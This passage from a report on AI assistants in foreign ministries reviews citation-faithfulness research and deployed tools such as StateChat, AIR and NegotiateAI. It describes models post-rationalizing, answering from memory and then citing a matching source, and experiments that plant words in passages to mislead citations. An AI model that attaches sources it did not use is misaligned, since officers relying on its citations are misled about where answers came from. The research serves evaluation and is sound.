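| *ContextCite* | Dozens of further runs, and access to word probabilities | Removing the passage would make the statement less likely |
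| MIRAGE | Access to the model's internal values | The passage changed the words the model chose |

Showing that a source influenced an answer doesn't prove that the answer is true. If the model had misread the 2026 note, both *ContextCite* and MIRAGE should still point to the note. That would help a developer find the mistake, but it would mislead an officer who took it as support for the answer. For official use, checking whether the sources support the answers seems more worthwhile than measuring influence, which can be done on a sample to learn how the assistant behaves.

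### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two scores that later work has widely adopted. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

citation recall = supported statements / all statements = 4 / 5 = 0.80

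citation precision = supporting citations / all citations = 5 / 6 = 0.83

Judges test support by putting "according to the cited pages" in front of a statement and asking whether the result is true. Under Liu and colleagues' rule for statements that need several sources, the citations to the 2023 cable and the 2026 note both count as good, because the two documents together show that B changed its position, though neither is enough alone. The only bad citation is the one to the meeting record for operators' complaints.

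Each score is easy to inflate by itself. An assistant that cited all its passages after every statement could have high recall but would have low precision. One that cited a single statement correctly and left the other four uncited would have a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.20. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.82 for the officer's answer.

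Neither score falls when the answer leaves something out. The answer omits the annex's rule that permits are still required within 12 nautical miles of the coast, but its statement that B asks only for advance notice passes because the 2026 note supports it. If the model had also left out the claim about operators, both scores would be 1.00, even though an officer relying on the answer could still send a repair ship into coastal waters without a permit.

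The scores are the same whether the search missed the annex or the model received it and ignored it. Checking the answer against the question doesn't help much either. Besrour and colleagues looked for gaps by splitting each question into parts. Together with citations written into the text, this raised their score for support from 0.64 to 0.70, on a scale from −1 to 1, but required substantially more computing. This check would miss the omission here because the officer never asked about coastal waters. A tester can catch it only with a list of points that a good answer must contain, written by someone who knows the file.

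### Correct and faithful citations

Even when a cited document supports a statement, the model may not have taken the statement from it. For example, the model could have learned about B's 2023 demand for permits from news in its training data, written the statement from memory, and then cited the 2023 cable from its retrieved passages. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such a citation correct but unfaithful. They define a citation as faithful if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and helped cause the model to write it. They call answering first and finding a source later "post-rationalization".

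An officer checking a single sentence can reasonably ignore whether the model drew it from the cable or from memory, since she can use it if the cable supports it. The difference matters for later questions, because a model that answers from memory and then looks for matching text is likely to find confirmation and overlook contrary evidence, and filing a new note may not change its answer. Even if such a model's citations hold now, they would be weak evidence that its later answers will follow the files.

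Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations. They had it answer questions from Wikipedia passages, then copied a few words from each answer into a different passage and asked again. If the model had used the original passage, it would be expected to keep citing that passage rather than switch to the altered one. Among new answers that repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

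Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control, running the same input without the planted words:

effect = share citing the passage with the words planted − share citing it without them

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. In one set of questions, the model cited 58 of 69 such passages somewhere in the new answer, but it had cited all 69 without any planting, so planting did not raise this count. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the statement in question, they found an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points.

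For relevant but uncited passages, their effect was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 2.9% on a set drawn from other web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

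Khan and Bhuyan's figures are far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found, but the two teams used different models and counted differently. Khan and Bhuyan's models had 7 billion parameters, compared with 104 billion for Wallat and colleagues' model, and declined to answer between 15% and 52% of the questions. Neither team's figures measure the rate of unfaithful citations in ordinary use, because few archives contain planted words. However, the set phrases in diplomatic files may cause similar errors.

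Training a model to answer correctly does not necessarily improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of their model that other teams had trained to search by rewarding correct final answers. The planted words misled two of them about as often as the original model, and the third slightly more often. The test was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

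van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to see how it decides to add a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal values from one run to the other to see which of them switched the citation on or off. Much depended on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The model's internal state at the moment it gave the answer mattered less than they had expected. Their conclusion is that a citation can come from a shallow matching process that runs alongside the answering.

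The experiment used one model and questions with a single short answer, so it does not show how larger models cite in a long brief. If they work similarly, they could cite a document about B's repair rules just because it names B. That would explain why the meeting record was cited for a claim about operators' complaints. A ministry's assistant would have many chances to make this mistake, because nearly every document in its search results names the right country.

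*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement between an answer and a passage doesn't show where the answer came from. If a model answers "Paris" both with and without a passage that names Paris, the answer could come from the passage or from the model's memory. If the passage is changed to name Rome, an answer of "Rome" follows the passage and an answer of "Paris" follows memory. On 120 questions with passages altered in this way, Llama 3.1 8B followed the passage 75 times and its memory 37 times. On a larger set, it followed the passage 94% of the time.

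The result was less reassuring when the model was given evidence for both answers. On 113 of the questions, it gave the answer from memory 65% of the time, the other answer 7% of the time, and a reply that matched neither the rest of the time. The officer's search also returns both B's old position and its new one, and a model that learned the old one in training might repeat it. A ministry can test for this by changing a date or a number in a test copy of a note and checking whether the answer changes.

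The same experiments give a rough idea of how far to trust measured influence. Given one answer based on the passage and one based on the model's memory, *ContextCite*'s scores distinguished them 87% of the time. A simpler measure, the size of the change in the model's internal state, did so 96% of the time. Both figures are based on only 112 answers.

The labels on a document can also affect whether a model cites it. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) told three models whether a person or a language model had written each document. When they truthfully labelled the relevant documents as machine-written and the others as human-written, 60% of GPT-4's citations went to relevant documents. When they swapped the labels without changing the texts, 66% did. These are older models, and the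 study did not cover labels such as "embassy report" or "press summary". Still, the author and status fields that help a search may also bias the citations, so a ministry should test the assistant with and without those fields.

### What audits have found

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote cited answers, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Human judges found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences on average and that 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. The judges also tended to rate answers as more helpful when their citations were less accurate. Liu and colleagues suspect that engines which copied closely from their sources cited them accurately but included text that did not answer the question. Those engines do not represent current systems, but later audits followed the same pattern. The audit was also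 expensive, since Yue and colleagues put the average cost of human judging at about $1 for each answer and source.

Specialist tools also hallucinate. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested AI research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sold to lawyers. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered them before the test and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. The best tool answered 65% of the questions accurately. Another gave incomplete answers, such as refusals or claims without proper citations, more than 60% of the time.

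LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A tool can keep that promise about its links and still give wrong answers. The company's tool, for example, described a standard from an abortion case as still in force, although the Supreme Court had since overruled the case. Ministries buying an assistant should ask suppliers whether their promise covers only the links or also the accuracy of the answers.

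News answers are closer to what diplomats read every day. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants with the BBC. According to the EBU, journalists rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. According to the full report, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included cases where an assistant attributed a false claim to a broadcaster. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while every other assistant was below 25%, so the average is a poor guide to any one product.

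The EBU's press release (2025) reports that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an account of the study by the German broadcaster DW, mentions an answer that still named Jens Stoltenberg as NATO Secretary General after Mark Rutte had taken over. The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC test, in which 51% of answers had significant problems. The comparable figure for the later study was 37%, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

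By 2026, most citation links worked, but many statements were judged to lack support from the pages they cited. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from the web, using 130 queries. Their software extracted each statement with its citation, fetched the cited page and asked a language model whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the statement. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. The share of statements judged to be supported ranged from 39% to 77%, with Claude Opus 4.5 the highest. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its cited pages were relevant, but only 48% of its statements were judged to be supported.

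Someone who opens a few links to see whether they look right would therefore miss most of the failures. But the support figures may understate how often the citations hold. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The judge also marked uncertain cases as failures. Onweller and colleagues, who work at the consultancy PwC, checked only 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand.

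Other tests give quite different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, a 2026 paper on invented web addresses, cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another, drawn from questions people had asked Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Results depend heavily on the questions and on how strictly the judge grades, so none of these percentages can replace a test on a ministry's own files.

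The comparison within Onweller and colleagues' study is more informative because the judge stayed the same. The researchers varied the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 per report for two models. As the limit rose, GPT-5.4's support fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links and the relevance of the pages hardly changed. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. Longer searches may also lead models to make more specific claims, which are harder to support. Repeated searching could find B's annex, but it may also produce an answer whose citations need more checking.

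When several models share the work, a citation can also go wrong before the final text is written. In the systems that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, some models write short research notes and another turns them into a report. A sentence in the report may match a note that misstates its source. Each note also numbers its sources separately, so the same number can refer to different documents. The instructions for the human judges warn against confusing these numbers and suggest searching for paraphrases, because the report may not repeat the source's words. An officer with ten minutes before a meeting would not have time to check every sentence this way.

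### Showing the source to the reader

How much an officer can check in those ten minutes depends on what the screen shows. The studies above measure citations, not screens, so the comparison below relies on reasoning from the undersea-cable example.

| Display | What the officer can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the document | That it exists, who wrote it, its date and status | The supporting sentence may be hard to find, or absent |
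| Highlighted sentence | Whether the wording supports the statement | An exception may stand outside the highlight |
| Full source beside the answer | The sentence in its context | An exception may be in another document |
| "No source found" | Which statements need another source | The search may have missed a source that exists |

A bare link works well for a one-page note but poorly for an 80-page law or policy. If the assistant links to such a document for the claim about operators' complaints, the officer has to read all of it to establish that the reason is missing, whereas a single sentence would be enough to confirm the reason if it were there.

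A highlighted sentence removes most of that work. Onweller and colleagues mention that Anthropic, for example, offers developers a service that returns the exact source text behind a citation. Software can then easily confirm that the quoted words occur in the document, which catches invented quotations. This check does not show that the words support the statement. The assistant could highlight "B is reviewing its rules" beside the claim about operators, but the officer would see in seconds that the two do not match.

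The meaning of a highlight depends on how the software produced it. A checker highlights text that it classifies as supporting the statement, while MIRAGE highlights words that influenced the model. The two kinds of highlight could look the same on screen, and an officer will naturally take either one for support. An assistant should therefore label each highlight as support or influence.

With the full source open beside the answer, the officer can read the paragraphs before and after the highlighted passage, where reservations often appear. The 12-mile rule is in a separate annex, not in the 2026 note, so to show it the screen would also have to list related documents, including those that the search found but the answer did not cite. The annex ranked seventh by similarity in meaning in her search, so a list of the top ten would have included it.

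A visible "no source found" label is harder to overlook than a missing citation. Liu and colleagues hold that every statement about the world needs a source, however obvious it seems, because what is obvious to one reader may be new to another. An assistant that follows this rule would mark the claim about operators as unsourced instead of citing the meeting record for it. How often the label appears will depend partly on the model. Khan and Bhuyan gave four models the same passages and the same instruction to reply "I don't know" when the passages were insufficient, and the models still differed widely in how often they did so. The label should therefore come from a separate check of each statement rather than be left to the model writing the answer.

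## Tools in use in foreign ministries and international organisations

In 2024, about 150 U.S. State Department employees tested the first version of StateChat. This prototype had no connection to the Department's internal systems and could not search its files. It took hours to process an uploaded document and gave each user a single conversation, which it deleted after 24 hours. These details come from a machine-compiled copy of the *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), a guide the Department wrote for other agencies.

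### From 150 testers to 62,000 users

Testing soon showed that staff wanted uploads that worked and a connection to the Department's own data. When officers upload files, they choose which documents the software uses. An officer who uploaded only the 2023 cable on country B's repair permits would get an accurate summary of a position that B has since changed. A connection lets the software search files the officer may not know about, and the answer then depends on what the search finds.

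During the five-month beta, the Department admitted volunteers in stages until StateChat had 8,000 users. It warned them that "StateChat is in beta, and it shows." To choose new features, the team drew on six channels of feedback, about 800 survey responses and 22 interviews with heavy users, and put a shortlist to a vote. The ten most popular requests became the plan for the next six months. A vote like this is a good way to find out what annoys users, but it is less likely to reveal faults they can't see, such as a search that misses the newest cable.

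The U.S. Department of State also set conditions for ending the beta phase. The main functions had to work reliably under load, developers had to fix critical defects, and users had to keep coming back and give consistently good feedback. The Department also wanted enough support staff and its leaders' backing. Most of these conditions concern the software and its reception, and the Department tested the accuracy of answers separately.

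StateChat opened to the whole Department later in 2024. The June 2025 number below comes from CDO Magazine's *State Department Taps AI Chatbot to Help Form Foreign Service Selection Board* (2025), an article about using StateChat to choose members of promotion panels. The other numbers come from Smith (2026), *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*.

| Stage | Users |
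|---|---|
| Alpha test | 150 |
| End of the beta phase | 8,000 |
| First quarter of full operation | 12,000, rising to 23,000 |
| June 2025 | about 40,000 |
| June 2026 | more than 62,000 |

By June 2026, 98% of US diplomatic posts were using StateChat, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook*. The Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) describes this as "98% adoption across global posts", which is easy to misread as a share of staff. 62,000 users would be about 78% of the workforce, which TMF puts at 80,000.

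As of March 2025, fewer than half of StateChat's users opened it in a typical week. John Silson, an analytics director at the State Department, said that month that it averaged about 10,000 users a week and had received roughly 3 million prompts since its launch (FedScoop, *Mobile app, cable queries among planned expansions of State Department's AI chatbot*, 2025). StateChat had between 23,000 and 40,000 users in total at the time. Use may have become more regular since then.

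### What StateChat answers from

StateChat runs on technology from Palantir and on OpenAI models in Microsoft's cloud. Silson told FedScoop that the software adds instructions to each question, such as telling the model that it is a mid-career professional at the State Department and which format a summary should follow. Such instructions improve the tone and layout of an answer but contain no facts about country B.

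In March 2025 the Department was still working on letting staff query cables. Silson gave the examples of finding out when the Department had last met someone and what its officials had said around the world, and called this "a particularly powerful use case." It is also demanding, because a search that finds nine of ten cables about a foreign minister but misses the latest will give the wrong date for the last meeting.

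According to the 2026 playbook, StateChat's high-level security authorisation made it possible to add cables, SharePoint files and internal reports. The authorisation covers sensitive but unclassified data, so StateChat does not include classified cables. A search may therefore also return nothing because the relevant cable is classified.

Data quality is another obstacle. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) calls it the hardest remaining problem and describes practitioners working around systems that do not exchange data. It argues for shared cable archives, contact directories and collections of lessons learned. The article appeared only weeks before the playbook, so the complaint persisted despite whatever connection StateChat had to cables by then.

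FAMsearch is more limited and has a better-defined corpus. It answers questions from the Foreign Affairs Manual and its handbooks, which set out the Department's rules for its own work. The manual runs to 30,000 pages, according to IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook*. An officer might ask who must clear a given type of document, or which allowance applies to a transfer.

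Rules suit retrieval better than cables do, because a rulebook has numbered sections, each with one text in force at a time. An officer who sees the section beside the answer can check it in a minute. But if an office has changed its practice without updating the manual, FAMsearch will give the old rule in clear modern prose, perhaps to people who would never have looked it up. The mismatch is at least easier to notice when many more people read the rule, provided that they have somewhere to report it.

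Smith reports that FAMsearch, which used to have its own tab, now runs in the background of StateChat. The Department presents this as a first step towards agents that work together without users opening each one. Officers no longer have to know that FAMsearch exists, but they also no longer choose the corpus, so the screen has to show whether an answer came from the manual, a cable or the model's memory.

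### The time it saves

The Department surveyed StateChat's users between 26 August and 26 September 2025. According to Smith, 3,700 employees began the survey and 2,706 gave enough answers to analyse. Among regular users, 90% reported saving time, and 96% said they would recommend the tool. The average reported saving was 1.6 hours per week per task.

Employees chose whether to take part, and the Department warned against drawing statistical inferences from the results. People who like a tool are probably more willing to answer questions about it. The 2,706 were less than 7% of the roughly 40,000 users StateChat had that June. The 90% refers to regular users, which leaves out those who tried StateChat and gave up. The survey is good evidence that a couple of thousand employees find StateChat useful, but it can't show what share of the Department does.

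Regular users who saved no time blamed the quality of the answers, the time spent verifying them and poor integration with other systems. Some spent longer checking answers than they would have spent doing the task by hand, according to IBTimes UK. Some early enthusiasts gradually stopped using the tool because of what the playbook calls "accumulated small barriers", including promised features that never arrived.

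The time it takes to check sources also makes positive survey answers about time saved harder to interpret. An officer who opens every cited passage and one who opens none could both report saving an hour, but the second may have saved it by skipping the check. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if they ask only about time.

Official figures for the total saving do not agree. The table converts each into hours a year, assuming 52 working weeks.

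| Figure | Source | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 to 30,000 hours a week, March 2025 | FedScoop, from the Department | 1.0 to 1.6 million |
| 20,000 hours a week across the main uses | TMF | 1.0 million |
| Nearly 2 million hours projected for 2026 | TMF | 2.0 million |
| 2 hours a week per user, if all 62,000 saved that much | TMF | 6.4 million |

Some of these differences may arise because the lower TMF total covers only the main uses and many of the 62,000 users presumably open StateChat only occasionally. Even so, at 2 hours each, only 10,000 users would account for 20,000 hours a week. The Department's estimate was already at least that high in March 2025, when StateChat had far fewer users. TMF's figure is also 2 hours per user, while the playbook's is 1.6 hours per task, which would give someone who uses StateChat for three tasks a saving of 4.8 hours if the savings add up.

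TMF values the 2026 saving at $94 million, or about $47 an hour, against its investment of $18.2 million. The reliability of that comparison depends on the number of hours saved, which users estimated themselves. The size of the individual saving is at least plausible. In a St. Louis Federal Reserve Bank study cited in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), AI users reported saving 5.4% of their time, or a little over 2 hours in a 40-hour week, though these were also their own estimates.

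In an earlier project at the U.S. Department of State, software translated and extracted data from more than 115,000 documents, and the Department reports that financial data became 28% more accurate. Accountants can compare an extracted figure with the lease it came from. A political brief can't be checked against a set of correct answers in this way, but a ministry could have specialists grade a sample of briefs written with and without the assistant.

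### Tools that officers put together themselves

The Department also uses AI tools other than StateChat. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski, 2026) describes an event at which ten teams of diplomats each built a working tool in six hours, without developers. The tools included chatbots for negotiation training and a briefing companion for officers moving to a new post. Training staff use Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user selects, to let new officers ask questions about procedural guidance. Kruchoski spent 16 years at the Department and now works for a consultancy that helps organisations adopt such technology, so he has reasons to present it favourably.

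One officer described using three AI systems in succession to analyse reactions to a major policy speech, synthesise cable traffic and draft strategic recommendations, which took an afternoon instead of several days. The work went from finding and summarising information to proposing options, and any errors in one system's output passed to the next. Unless the officer kept the citations at every step, whoever cleared the recommendations would find it hard to trace a claim back to a cable.

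Other institutions have adopted AI assistants more slowly. In a chatbot pilot described in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), practitioners used the tool to condense talking points, shorten text for social media and make rough translations for human translators to check. Some objected throughout on ethical and environmental grounds, and participants generally remained cautious.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, assembled an assistant for his own use by connecting existing open-source programs, none of which he wrote (Balakrishnan, 2026, *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore*). It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, with 8 gigabytes of memory, and he sends it questions by WhatsApp, in text or speech. Its corpus consists of speeches and transcripts that he selects, particularly his own. The software searches them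 by meaning, records how people and events are connected, and turns the material into wiki pages that he can read on his other devices. Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafts speeches and briefs.

The design suits a minister who was due to visit 12 countries that month and needed facts while travelling. Because Balakrishnan chose the assistant's documents, he has a fair idea of what it can and can't answer. No StateChat user knows the Department's cables that well. His own speeches are a sound source for checking what Singapore has said in public, but a poor one for finding out what another government told his embassy in private, and he deliberately keeps such reporting out. He told the audience that anyone who broke into the system would get his phone number and summaries of foreign policy.

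The minister's evidence that the assistant works is that he has not dared to switch it off. That carries some weight because he is busy, but he built the assistant and is its only user. When a new version of the main program came out, he installed it on a second computer and left the old one running because the transition was not smooth. A ministry with thousands of users would need dedicated staff to manage such changes.

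### Narrower tools at the OECD, the ILO and UNCTAD

International organisations have tended to restrict what their assistants will do. The clearest case is AIR, the OECD's AI policy assistant for policymakers, researchers and analysts. *Exploring the use of LLMs in policy tasks* (Choi, Longar et al., 2024) describes its corpus of more than 1,000 OECD documents on AI policy and over 2,000 policy initiatives from 71 countries and territories. AIR accepts questions in English and answers only if a document states the answer explicitly. It does not remember earlier questions or combine sources into a research summary.

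AIR first lists documents that may be relevant and puts a warning beside those with low similarity to the question. The user then picks one, and AIR answers from that document alone, links the pages it used and opens the original PDF beside the answer. A person therefore chooses the source, which is the step where retrieval often goes wrong. But AIR could not have shown the desk officer that country B had changed its position, because that conclusion requires two documents. She would have had to ask about the 2023 cable and the 2026 note separately and compare the answers herself.

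In tests, the search ranked the most relevant document first for 73% of questions about OECD policy documents, so an assistant that always answered from the top result would start from a less suitable document about a quarter of the time. The search performed somewhat worse on the OECD's library of publications, and it also performed worse on policy documents from non-Western countries.

Choi and colleagues also watched 12 policy analysts use AIR. The median number of clicks was 64% lower than with existing OECD tools, and search time was 46.8% lower. The analysts also completed more tasks and answered more accurately, especially on complex questions. The group was small and the developers ran the test themselves, but it is still better evidence than a satisfaction survey because it measured speed and accuracy.

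AIR also filters questions on politically sensitive subjects, which raised its score for neutral language by 18 percentage points. But it was hard to decide what to filter. Analysts who reviewed a set of machine-written test questions at first disagreed on 51.1% of them about whether AIR should avoid the question or answer it with caution. Staff at a foreign ministry would probably disagree too, and it would be wise for them to discuss this before the software's default settings determine which questions it avoids.

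The International Labour Organization's training centre (ITCILO) built AnswerMate, an assistant that answers questions about the centre's internal rules. Staff log in with a username and password, and the answers come with source documents and extracts. According to ITCILO's *grounding GenerativeAI in trusted information (IGS)*, the model's instructions rank the statute first, then regulations and rules, then circulars and policies, then information notices. The software combines keyword search with search by meaning and adds keywords and topics to each passage, so that results depend less on how a user words the question. A disclaimer explains the chatbot's limits, and the tool refers users to the people responsible for each document.

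If a recent information notice simplifies a regulation, an assistant that prefers the newest text would repeat the simplification. Ranking sources by authority solves this problem. Diplomatic files also have a rough order of authority, with treaties at the top and talking points near the bottom. However, this order helps only with questions about what binds the ministry itself. It would not show which of two embassy reports describes B's position correctly. ITCILO says it found the best combination of search settings by experiment but gives no figures.

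UNCTAD built its assistant entirely from open-source software. It runs on a rented machine that costs about $144 a month, or $77 with a longer contract. Hopp compares this with $15,000 a month for 500 licences of Microsoft's Copilot at 2024 prices. The comparison leaves out the salaries of the people who build and maintain the tool, which could easily exceed the price of the licences. Any number of people can have the assistant open, but it answers their questions one at a time.

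Control may matter more than price. An in-house tool keeps both the documents and the users' questions, which can be just as revealing, inside the organisation. No supplier can withdraw a feature or change the model without notice. In exchange, UNCTAD accepted a less polished product and models that Hopp expected to remain slightly less capable than the best commercial ones. The tool shows the retrieved texts and their metadata beside each answer, so users can spot a figure that appears in none of the texts. Hopp adds that this works only if users know to check, and in 2024 UNCTAD had yet to roll out the tool and train its users.

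### Prototypes at the German Foreign Office

During negotiations on the UN's Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy, the German Foreign Office had to read hundreds of submissions from governments, companies and campaign groups. Its Data Innovation Lab asked the contractor Omdena to build an assistant to search, summarise and compare them. A team of 14 built the prototype in 12 weeks. Omdena's *Modernizing Diplomacy* reports a test corpus of 15 submissions on seven topics, so the prototype covered only a small part of what officers had to read. Its answers named the source document, and policy officers still made the final judgements.

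Omdena's own scores support a weaker claim than its description of the prototype as verified with "no hallucinations". The team used TruLens, an evaluation toolkit that grades answers from 0 to 1. Its groundedness score measures how well an answer is supported by the retrieved text.

| Answers drawn from | Groundedness | Relevance | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries that copy sentences from the submission | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
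| Summaries that reword the submission | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With a groundedness of 0.88, some statements may lack support, even if no single answer was flagged. Copied sentences scored as closer to the source, while reworded summaries scored better at answering the question, so a ministry would have to choose between them. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off in search engines in 2023. The copied version looks safer for a negotiator who needs to know whether a government "supports" or "could support" a clause.

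The software wrote both kinds of summary when it loaded each submission, and the assistant later searched these summaries. If a summary left out a reservation, the officer would find out only by opening the original submission.

The prototype also tried to show which participants agreed with one another. It turned each position into numbers and measured the distance between them. The team chose Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences number by number:

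d(a, b) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a_d − b_d|

For the pairs used earlier to explain cosine similarity, the distance between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 2, and between (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 8. Omdena preferred this measure because it gave the widest readable range of differences. A wide range makes a chart clearer, but it doesn't prove that the distances match real disagreements.

Omdena tried three methods of automatically sorting participants in UN processes into groups, and all three failed. It attributes this to the participants sharing so much diplomatic phrasing that their differences are hard to detect. Two governments may use the same paragraph about human rights online but disagree about who should enforce those rights. Omdena now considers a map of who demands what from whom more promising than a comparison of wording. A delegation would be unwise to choose its allies from a chart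 of participants' positions until someone who followed the negotiations has checked it.

*Harnessing AI for International Negotiations* (2025), by the organisers of an Internet Governance Forum session, likewise calls the tool a proof of concept. The Foreign Office has also tested a second prototype. Its contractor, Telekom MMS, wrote software that collects documents from the UN Digital Library and loads them into the German federal administration's own cloud, where a language model can summarise them. Telekom MMS's *Use Data Faster* lists faster decisions among the benefits but gives no measurement. Running the tool on government infrastructure is still an advance on the first prototype, which used Amazon's cloud.

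The table compares the tools. The last column lists only measured results, so it excludes what users or suppliers reported without measurement.

| Tool | Corpus | Source display | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | OECD documents and national AI policies | Page links, with the PDF alongside | Best document first for 73% of questions; faster searches by 12 analysts |
| AnswerMate | Internal rules of the ILO's training centre | Documents and extracts | None published |
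| UNCTAD's tool | Documents that the organisation loads | Retrieved texts with metadata | Running cost only |
| German prototype | 15 submissions to one negotiation | Name of the source document | Automated scores of 0.88 to 0.99 |
| Balakrishnan's assistant | Published speeches and transcripts | Wiki pages made from the corpus | None published |

StateChat has far more users than all of these tools combined, but its best-known figures measure adoption and satisfaction. The most informative test of people working with an assistant involved 12 people at the OECD. A ministry could repeat that test in a week or two with its own staff and files.

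### How diplomats elsewhere use AI

There is little evidence on the use of these tools outside Washington. *Leveraging AI in Diplomacy* (Mamakou, Markantoni and Kargas, 2025) draws on an emailed questionnaire answered by 39 people. They included ambassadors, counsellors and attachés, but also consultants, trainees and advisers at ELIAMEP, the Greek think tank where one of the three researchers works.

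The respondents had good basic digital skills and increasingly used AI for communication and for managing information, but few used more advanced applications such as predictive analytics. Respondents named lack of training, scarce resources, and ethical and legal worries as the main barriers, and demand for training was strong. With 39 answers, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way on a result near 50%, and this sample was not random. The results are therefore not a sound basis for comparing countries or ranks.

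The finding about training is more credible because it matches the State Department's experience. According to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, a page sponsored by technology companies, the department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI, but familiarity with the tool does not necessarily give users confidence about when to question its answers. Few foreign ministries could run a training programme of that size.

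### Whether small delegations gain most

Supporters often argue that these tools help small states more than large ones. Countries negotiating a global plastics treaty in Geneva in August 2025 had filed their positions on a UN website, in no useful order. Some delegations from poorer countries had only two people, who had to read what dozens of staff read for larger delegations. If 160 countries had each filed one ten-page statement, the two would have had 1,600 pages to read, or 800 each.

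Germany's development agency, GIZ, built an app called NegotiateAI for treaty negotiators. It sorts submissions by theme, compares countries' positions, tracks changes in the draft treaty and answers questions in several languages. GIZ's *Negotiate more effectively with AI* says this makes it easier to find countries with similar positions. The app is free and open source, and GIZ was preparing versions for the 2025 climate conference in Brazil and for meetings of a biodiversity fund.

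The app should narrow the gap in reading between large and small delegations, even though both can use it. A delegation with dozens of readers already knows what the submissions contain, while a delegation of two may not have opened most of them. The app helps much less with the other advantages of size. Two people still can't attend four parallel sessions or talk to twenty counterparts over coffee, and positions often shift in those conversations before anyone writes them down.

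Small delegations are also the least able to check the assistant's answers. Some StateChat users found that verification took longer than the task itself, even though they worked for a large ministry. The software may also be worst at handling the documents that matter most to a small state. AIR performed poorly on documents from non-Western countries, and Juhasz and colleagues had their poorest search results for South Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa. A Pacific delegation looking for allies could get a less complete account of its neighbours' positions than of the European one.

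The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* warns that if every delegation uses similar systems, their framings and language may converge, and that diplomats who rely on them may lose the ability to write and analyse under pressure. Convergence could hurt small states more, since they have fewer specialists to write an independent analysis. But a delegation that would otherwise have no time for analysis loses little by starting from a generic one.

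The provider of the tool may also have a stake in the talks. Germany, which paid for NegotiateAI, was itself pursuing clear rules against plastic pollution. Nothing suggests that GIZ misused its position, but a delegation's questions show what it is worried about, and a cautious delegation would prefer to run its own copy. The code is free, and UNCTAD's experience suggests that the machine would be cheap. Finding someone to run it is harder, and Hopp names the shortage of such staff as the main drawback of building in-house. Digital Watch Observatory's *Transforming Diplomacy for a Shared Tomorrow* reports that a participant from the Cook Islands, at a session held by the German Foreign Office, pointed out that smaller nations lack resources even for ordinary diplomatic training, but still saw AI tools as a possible help.

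The app plausibly helps delegates with reading, but its effect on results is unproven. GIZ bases its case on what the app can do and how badly small delegations need it. A fair trial would give pairs of negotiators the same submissions, let half the pairs use the app, and ask each pair to list the countries that would support a given clause. Specialists who had followed the talks could then check the lists, counting both the countries wrongly included and the supporters left out.

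## Confidential files, planted material and changes of supplier

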